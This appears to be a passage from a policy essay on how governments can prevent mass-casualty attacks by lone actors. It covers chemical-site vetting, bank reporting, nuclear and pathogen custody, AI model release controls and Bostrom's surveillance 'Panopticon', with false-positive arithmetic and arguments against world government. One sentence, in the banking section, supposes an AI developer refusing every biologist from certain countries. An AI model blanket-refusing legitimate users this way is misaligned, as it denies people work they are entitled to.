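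A German case shows these powers working together. In 2018 a foreign intelligence service told German authorities about a man in Cologne who had bought large numbers of castor beans online. Police searched his flat, found ricin made from the beans and arrested him before he could attack, as Florian Flade describes in *The June 2018 Cologne Ricin Plot* (2018). The sellers had records of the purchases but could not know who the buyer was in contact with. The intelligence service could connect his purchases to his contacts, and the police had the power to enter his flat.

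A central service may still fail to share what it knows. The CIA learned in early 2000 that two of the future September 11 hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and that one of them had an American visa. Nobody put them on the watchlist until late August 2001, when both were already in the country.

### The lapse of American chemical-site rules

From 2007 until July 2023, an American programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards combined most of these powers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran it, and it applied to sites with large quantities of chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, describes how it worked. About 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical sites counted as high-risk. Each high-risk site needed a security plan that met 18 standards. Inspectors from CISA, a DHS agency,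 were supposed to visit every two years and could order a site to fix its faults.

These sites also had to run four background checks on staff and unescorted visitors, which CISA lists as identity, criminal history, permission to work and terrorist ties. An employer can arrange the first three without the government's help, but the last requires the federal terrorist watchlist, which private companies can't see. If the government published the list, suspects would learn that they were being watched, and people listed by mistake could lose their jobs.

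Sites could use the list without seeing it. They could send names directly to CISA, use another DHS vetting programme, scan a transport worker's credential or inspect a federal badge. All four methods relied on federal vetting, though CISA thought inspecting a badge was less secure because the badge might be fake or out of date.

DHS vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. The vetting cost roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 per match. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and neither DHS nor GAO says what the 13 intended. But the count leaves out anyone who did not apply for a job because of the check.

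Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme expire on 28 July 2023, although the industry had wanted to keep it. A trade association urged senators to pass a renewal bill, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. The programme's roughly 100 inspectors at first moved to a voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

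Four months later, a CISA official, Kelly Murray, estimated that the missed checks would probably have found a suspected terrorist by then, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. Past figures support the estimate. CISA had been checking about 9,000 new names a month, with about one match in every 38,000. At those rates, four months of checks would produce an average of 0.94 matches and have about a 61 per cent chance of producing at least one. If hiring continued at the same rate, employers had taken on about 360,000 unchecked people by December 2026, and checking them would have produced about nine matches on average.

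### What the voluntary programme could not replace

The voluntary programme, ChemLock, offers free advice, training and exercises. Unlike the old programme, it can't check names against the watchlist or make a careless site improve. An executive at the chemical distributor Brenntag expected his company to keep its security plans but worried about companies with less money, according to Quartz's *The US government is eager to restore powers*. Binding rules exist to reach companies like these, which don't take part voluntarily.

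The government then cut the voluntary programme too. CISA had 214 active staff working on chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later, and most on-site assessments stopped. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One said its CISA contact had coordinated police, firefighters and a railway company when a campfire spread to its fence.

The safety benefits of the rest of the programme are harder to show. The American Chemistry Council's *By the Numbers* (2024) cites a DHS estimate that regulated sites had increased their security measures by 60 per cent, but more measures do not necessarily mean less risk. HSToday's *DHS should take actions to measure reduction in chemical facility vulnerability* reports that GAO had earlier found DHS was not measuring how far its inspections reduced a site's vulnerability. By June 2026 CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse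 either, and its old inspection data were no longer in a form auditors could readily use. The case for restoring the watchlist check is therefore stronger than the case for restoring the other standards.

In September 2026, the programme was still not running. GAO recommended that CISA at least find a way for companies to check their staff voluntarily. DHS rejected this, citing the cost and the legal and privacy problems of collecting personal information without the authority of the old law. These problems are real, but the programme had handled the same kind of information for eight years.

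Another law that private defenders rely on is close to expiring. The 2015 protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks were due to lapse on 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend them to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A legal protection that Congress must keep renewing may lapse even when nearly everyone who uses it wants it to continue.

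### Making banks watch their customers

A government can also order private firms to look for criminals and report them. Banks have done this the longest. Under anti-money-laundering laws, they must identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones to a national financial intelligence unit without warning the customer. The unit can compare reports from different banks, which no bank could do alone. Japan had no similar system for chemical purchases in 1994.

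Authorities seize very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) that governments seized or froze less than 1 per cent of illicit flows, and probably around 0.2 per cent. Europol estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that European authorities froze 2.2 per cent of criminal profits and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that anti-money-laundering rules affected less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and cost companies over a hundred times what governments recovered.

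Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, so all three percentages are rough. Seizures are also an incomplete measure of success, because a bank report may help convict a smuggler whose money is already gone, and the rules may make some crimes too much trouble to attempt. In a GAO survey of six federal agencies published in 2020, an estimated 72 per cent of investigators had used such reports between 2015 and 2018. That shows the reports are useful, though not that they are worth their cost.

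Banks send far more reports than investigators can follow up. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter rules, a median of 4 per cent of banks' reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) argues that heavier fines may make banks' reports of suspected criminals less informative, because governments fine banks for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer. Suppose investigators can examine 1,000 reports a year. If banks send 1,000 reports, 100 of them about real criminals, investigators can find all 100. If fear of fines makes banks send 100,000, with 150 about real criminals, investigators who choose at random will find one or two on average. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging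 banks a fee for each report.

Banks can also avoid trouble by closing accounts that look risky. This has hurt charities and companies that send migrants' earnings home. An AI developer with a similar duty might refuse every biologist from certain countries instead of investigating the few who seemed suspicious.

The banking evidence suggests that requiring reports is unlikely to stop 99 per cent of attempts. Reporting is especially weak against cheap plots. The September 11 attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000, and the 9/11 Commission's staff found that no bank had reported any of the hijackers' transactions beforehand. DNA suppliers have an easier task in one respect, because a sequence from a dangerous virus is inherently more suspicious than a bank transfer. They also send so few reports that trained people can read each one. A government that extended the reporting duty to AI developers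 would need to keep reports that rare, perhaps by requiring a person to investigate before each one is sent.

### Inputs that a government can see and hold

A government can watch fewer people if an attack requires a scarce material that the government can control. Nuclear weapons are the closest example, because making their fissile material takes a large industrial plant. The United States made the material a government monopoly in 1946 and did not allow private ownership until 1964.

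Custody can also extend abroad. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, where it had been stored in a poorly guarded warehouse, and flew it to Tennessee. That was enough for some 20 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure. Each state can guard its own stock, so the world does not need a single custodian, but it does need common accounts and outside inspectors to detect missing material.

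Pathogens are much harder to lock away than uranium because they reproduce, so someone who steals a few living bacteria can grow billions. Officially, only two laboratories in the world hold the smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. But in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA it had ordered by post. Guarding natural samples therefore protects less as DNA synthesis improves.

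Skill may be the scarcest input for a biological attack. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who studied Aum Shinrikyo, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult's record fits this, since its sarin killed people and its anthrax did not. No government can physically secure skill, and better AI teachers could make it less scarce.

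Advanced AI is visible while a company is training it and almost invisible afterwards. Suppose a chip performs a quadrillion (10^15) calculations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Training a model with 10^26 calculations in 100 days then takes

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Such chips, with cooling and other equipment, might draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. But a finished model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that a thief could carry in a pocket.

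| | Nuclear weapon | Engineered pathogen | Advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarcest input** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Practical skill | Thousands of advanced chips for training |
| **Visibility** | Large, distinctive plants | Looks like ordinary laboratory work | Large data centres, but copies are easy to hide |
| **Can a small sample multiply?** | No | Yes, by growing | Yes, by copying |
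| **Best place for control** | Fissile material | DNA orders and known pathogen stocks | Chips, and weights before release |

*Inputs for three dangerous technologies*

Chips also become a weaker point of control as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take about 3,600 in two years. A government could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to inspect many more data centres.

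### Stopping a dangerous release

It is fairly simple to shut down a fixed site quickly. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The owner could not reopen it until the Commission agreed, and it stayed closed for about two years.

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take an AI model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions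 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would come too late, so a government would have to examine the model before release. Thirty days may be enough to run standard tests but not to fix a serious weakness.

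Export controls are also a poor substitute for a law on dangerous models. They are usually meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, and a developer can't easily use them to work out what would make a model safe enough to sell. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed test questions could help an attacker. But the government could publish its legal standard, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal without revealing the tests.

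The European Union has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission's authority over models still in development is less certain. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers these models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

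Several authorities that can each stop a release would catch more dangerous models than a single authority would, but they would also block more safe ones. Suppose three governments test every model independently. If each recognises a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. But if each also wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe models, at least one will object to 14 per cent of them. If all three used the same tests, they would block fewer safe models between them but might all miss the same danger.

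How well these powers work depends on the skill of the people who do the testing. Britain's AISI has built up considerable expertise, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year by 2025. The American institute that became CAISI had far less money, receiving up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Both have tested models mainly by agreement with the developers, and neither can order a developer to stop a release. Acting on their findings, or on those of private audits, requires an agency with legal authority and its own experts.

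### Public money and foreign suppliers

A government can pay for a disaster that would bankrupt any insurer. A $1 trillion loss is 20 times the value of a $50 billion company, but about 3 per cent of annual American output. The government can borrow the money and spread the cost over decades. The Price-Anderson Act already leaves the largest nuclear losses to Congress.

Public money can also keep a defence available. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine, who would not supply it without protection from lawsuits, so Congress made the federal government the defendant instead. Several governments could share the cost, but whoever pays should be able to set safety conditions, or companies will take risks at the taxpayer's expense.

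No national government can search a laboratory in another country without that country's consent. The closest thing to a worldwide law against single-actor attacks is UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control the materials. Each state writes and enforces its own laws to meet these requirements. This respects states' independence, but weak enforcement by a government that lacks money, laboratories or interest can leave other countries exposed.

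International inspectors can check whether states do what they promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, only a support unit with a few staff. Biological facilities would also be harder to inspect, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and companies would worry about their commercial secrets.

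Inspectors also cannot stop a government from leaving a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. For DNA or AI, countries could refuse to trade with suppliers that ignored a common standard, much as the American funding rules push foreign DNA companies to screen. Trade restrictions give companies that want foreign customers a reason to comply, but they have much less effect on a developer that gives its model away.

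## Universal surveillance and the dangers of central power

Custody, export controls and customer checks all work by keeping something scarce away from an attacker. In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, the attacker needs only glass, metal and a battery, which every house contains. Suppliers can't stop him by refusing to sell, so somebody has to notice what he is doing and reach him in time.

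### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a system that could do this and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. It would work in five steps:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. (Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately.) People may take it off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles.
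2. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings.
3. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. Police may arrest the few people who carry on after repeated warnings.

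Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. AI and human supervisors would watch the officers.

Bostrom thinks technology may soon bring the system's cost down to about $140 per person a year. He calculates that it could then cover everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion, or about 0.9 per cent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

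The system could more easily prevent attacks that take longer to prepare or involve more suspicious preparations. The officers would have many chances to notice someone who spends weeks growing a virus, but someone who can build a bomb in a minute from a battery and a window pane might finish before the police arrive.

Bostrom concludes that some cases also need global governance strong enough to make every state comply, because one lax state could endanger all the others. He compares a state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. In theory, a dominant superpower could meet this requirement by imposing surveillance on all the others, even if no one considered it legitimate.

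Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat before building the Panopticon. It would take years to build, whereas a blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving days or even hours to respond. Governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

Bostrom says that the possibility of a vulnerable world is a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't recommend the Panopticon overall. He says there are weighty arguments on both sides and doesn't judge which side is stronger. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories.

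### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, which matches Bostrom's figure of one in a million. If the AI flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Jailing them all would nearly double the world's prison population.

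Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The hypothetical system would flag ten times that many. To meet his figure without further checks, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

A second check by human officers can clear many of the innocent people who were flagged, but it also lets some plotters go. Suppose careful officers clear 90 per cent of the innocent people and 0.1 per cent of the plotters, while officers applying stricter standards of evidence clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and 5 per cent of the plotters.

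| | Plotters caught | Innocent people caught | Innocent people per plotter | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7,920 | 8 million | 1,010 | 80 |
| AI, then careful officers | 7,912 | 800,000 | 101 | 88 |
| AI, then strict standards | 7,524 | 80,000 | 11 | 476 |

*Results of one or two stages of checking*

The careful officers bring the system to about Bostrom's ratio of a hundred to one. The strict standards are much fairer but miss six times as many plotters as the AI alone. If each plotter could destroy a city, even the 80 that the AI missed would be a catastrophe. In a doubtful case, an officer could ask questions or remove some equipment, which would be easier to justify than an arrest.

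The second check helps only if it can correct the AI's mistakes. Bostrom mentions an alternative in which 100 random citizens watch each anonymous recording, and the authorities see it if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigating. If each citizen has an independent 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person, about 3 per cent of recordings of innocent people reach the authorities. If a recording is misleading enough to raise that chance to 15 per cent, it has about a 94 per cent chance of reaching them. Checking 8 million people this way would take 800 million viewings.

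These figures treat screening as a single event, but the tags would screen people continuously. If the AI wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, the average person would have to satisfy an officer about once every three years. The ratio also depends on the number of plotters. With 80 instead of 8,000, the AI alone would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter.

### Whether the danger is growing

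The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world needs anything like this. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), his response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups become able to do more harm over time, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years earlier. Hanson also cites a plot by the researcher Anders Sandberg of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history. Lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar a nuclear weapon was about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

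This is a good reason not to build a Panopticon against past weapons. It is weaker evidence about a contagious pathogen, which spreads without a support team once released. AI might also replace some of the people needed to make it, though the trials of 2025 models gave only mixed evidence.

Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Someone who imagines an unlikely disaster that only a powerful government could prevent should also imagine the unlikely disasters it could cause. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government might, for example, decay, destroy civilisation or stop people from settling other planets. He thinks present forms of government are too incompetent to run the whole world for long. He worries most about a more competent world government with bad goals, because it could suppress its rivals and last.

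Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a harmful ideology captured it, the government might never let anyone try something better. A world government with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning catastrophic has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. With many states, people can often escape a bad one or learn from a better one, but the states can also fight nuclear wars, which a world government might prevent.

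### Tyranny without neighbours

Caplan, who argued that protection agencies would find it hard to collude, makes a detailed case against world government in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the worst of them did not last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to continue as before.

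Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by cutting itself off from the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no rivals and its leaders would have nothing to compare it with.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers are guesswork, and his historical evidence comes from very few regimes. However, his explanation gives a clear reason why the risk should be much higher with one country than with many.

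Caplan worries less about surveillance than about world government. Totalitarian regimes were already very stable without it, and after Stalin the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat to these regimes came from secret doubters inside the ruling party, whom ordinary surveillance would not reveal. But Caplan had in mind the two-way televisions of Orwell's *1984*, and the Panopticon would record far more. An AI that had listened to a future leader's private conversations since childhood might well detect such doubts.

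Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was that it might become totalitarian later. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving elsewhere.

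Supporters of stronger global institutions answer that weak government is dangerous too. A speaker in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* compares Somalia without a government to the Soviet Union under Stalin, and argues that lawlessness affected the average person more than Stalin's worst excesses did. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants no government, but Caplan is comparing one world government with many national ones.

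Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will persuade people to create a world government they do not need.

### Open societies and the search for defences

Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, arguing that the Panopticon would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes. A world surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and block any invention that might strengthen a rival group, including harmless ones. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to build its own, and the Panopticon would connect an AI that watched everyone to armed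 police.

Tabarrok also objects that a government able to solve a problem may not do so. Economists have long considered farm subsidies wasteful, but most countries still pay them because they benefit a small, well-organised group. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people, each of whom would have even less reason to object.

He would rely instead on rapid scientific progress in open societies, which may discover a defence before anyone uses a new weapon. Regulators who try to slow only the dangerous research may also slow the defences, and they may stop the wrong people. If governments banned a cheaper way to enrich uranium, power companies would probably obey, while a state that wanted nuclear weapons might not.

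The argument about defences is the weaker part of his case, because installing a defence can take much longer than using a weapon, and some weapons may have no affordable defence. His argument about incentives is stronger, because nothing in Bostrom's design makes the people in charge keep to its original purpose. But a world state would need new weapons less than countries that fear one another do, so it might seek them less eagerly than he expects.

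### Governments and insiders as the source

States have made far more biological weapons than private groups have. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned them while starting to greatly expand its own programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet programme was by far the largest in history and continued under Russia into at least the 1990s. In 1989 a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The United States also had a programme until 1969. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes how both countries bred pathogens to be hardier and more virulent.

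The Soviet programme supports both sides of the argument. A global authority with inspectors might have discovered it years earlier. But a government that ran its own Panopticon could exempt its weapons laboratories, leaving the most dangerous work unwatched while it monitored its citizens.

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, who had died by then, had acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, so he had legitimate access to anthrax. The investigation took more than eight years, 10,000 interviews and 80 searches. During it, investigators suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, but the department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) cleared him.

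The case against Ivins never went to trial. Outside scientists who reviewed the FBI's laboratory methods found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department replied that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation. If the Department was right, the attacker was one of the people the government trusted to defend against such attacks.

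A Panopticon would have its own trusted insiders. An officer who knew which activities the AI ignored could use that knowledge to avoid detection, or sell it. Officers and the people who chose what the AI looked for would therefore need at least as much supervision as everyone else.

### When more central power reduces expected harm

Suppose private attackers would otherwise kill an average of D people a year, and surveillance would prevent a share r of those deaths. Suppose it also raises the yearly chance that a murderous regime takes power by q, and that such a regime kills T people. Surveillance then saves lives on average if

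r × D > q × T

The table assumes that surveillance prevents 80 per cent of the deaths and that a murderous regime kills 100 million people, about as many civilians as totalitarian governments killed in the last century. The first two rows use Righetti's estimates of the yearly risk of a large engineered epidemic, now and with more capable AI, and assume that each epidemic kills 10 million people. The other two rows are hypothetical.

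| Yearly risk of a private attack | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Largest acceptable rise in the yearly risk of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15%, killing 10 million | 15,000 | 12,000 | 0.012 points |
| 1%, killing 10 million | 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.08 points |
| 0.1%, killing 1 billion | 1 million | 800,000 | 0.8 points |
| 10%, killing 1 billion | 100 million | 80 million | 80 points |

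*How much extra risk of tyranny surveillance could justify*

In the first row, surveillance would lead to more deaths than it prevented if it raised the annual risk of tyranny by more than about one in 8,000. In the last row, almost any government that could stop the attacks would be better than none.

Caplan's 25 per cent chance of tyranny under a single world government equals a steady risk of about 0.03 per cent a year. That is too high in the first row but acceptable in the second. However, Caplan means a tyranny that lasts a thousand years or more. If that were as bad as a billion deaths, a world government would have to save almost 300,000 lives a year to justify the risk, far more than in the second row but fewer than in the third.

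Counting only deaths makes surveillance look better than it is, because it leaves out the loss of freedom and the innocent people in prison. It also leaves out the future generations who would never live if an attack ended civilisation, and including them would favour surveillance. The share r could be much lower than 80 per cent, especially if Ćirković is right that oppression creates more people who want to destroy the world.

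The added risk of tyranny is also hard to estimate, because governments may build mass surveillance anyway. Bostrom argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. For example, if there is a 10 per cent chance of a terrible attack in the next few decades, and a 30 per cent chance that frightened governments would respond with a tyranny, the risk of tyranny from doing nothing is 3 per cent. A careful system that removed this risk would be the safer choice if its own chance of becoming a tyranny were 2 per cent, but not if it were 5 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities.

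### Limits on a surveillance system

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", meaning that it would suppress catastrophic risks while giving strong guarantees of people's freedom. Most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, rarely divides the work among people with different motives and often faces no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to make.

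Requiring police to get a warrant would not fit the Panopticon easily, because the tags would monitor everyone to find suspects. A person flagged by the AI's first check would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, and still only about 9 per cent after the strict second check. The law could still require a warrant before anyone decrypted a recording or learned the wearer's name. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that even home cameras that worked only with a warrant would be hard to remove and too tempting for a later government.

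Divided control would make such a takeover harder. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and any three can open a recording together. If each body has an independent 10 per cent chance of coming under the control of someone who wants to abuse the system, the chance that at least three do is just under 1 per cent. But the risks would not be independent if a single world government appointed friendly people to all five bodies, so divided control works best when the keyholders answer to different states.

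An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a surveillance power, but the legislature may renew the power. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date also works badly if the cameras stay in place, because a later government can switch them on again. The law would also have to require someone to remove the equipment and delete the recordings.

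Watching fewer people does the most to reduce false alarms. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might wear tags, or that the authorities might just keep people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment. Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people worldwide could carry out an attack with an engineered virus. A system that watched only them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent would flag about 89 innocent people, compared with 8 million if it watched everyone. If AI gave 10 million people the same ability, the system would wrongly flag about 10,000. If anyone could make the weapon, it would have to watch everyone.
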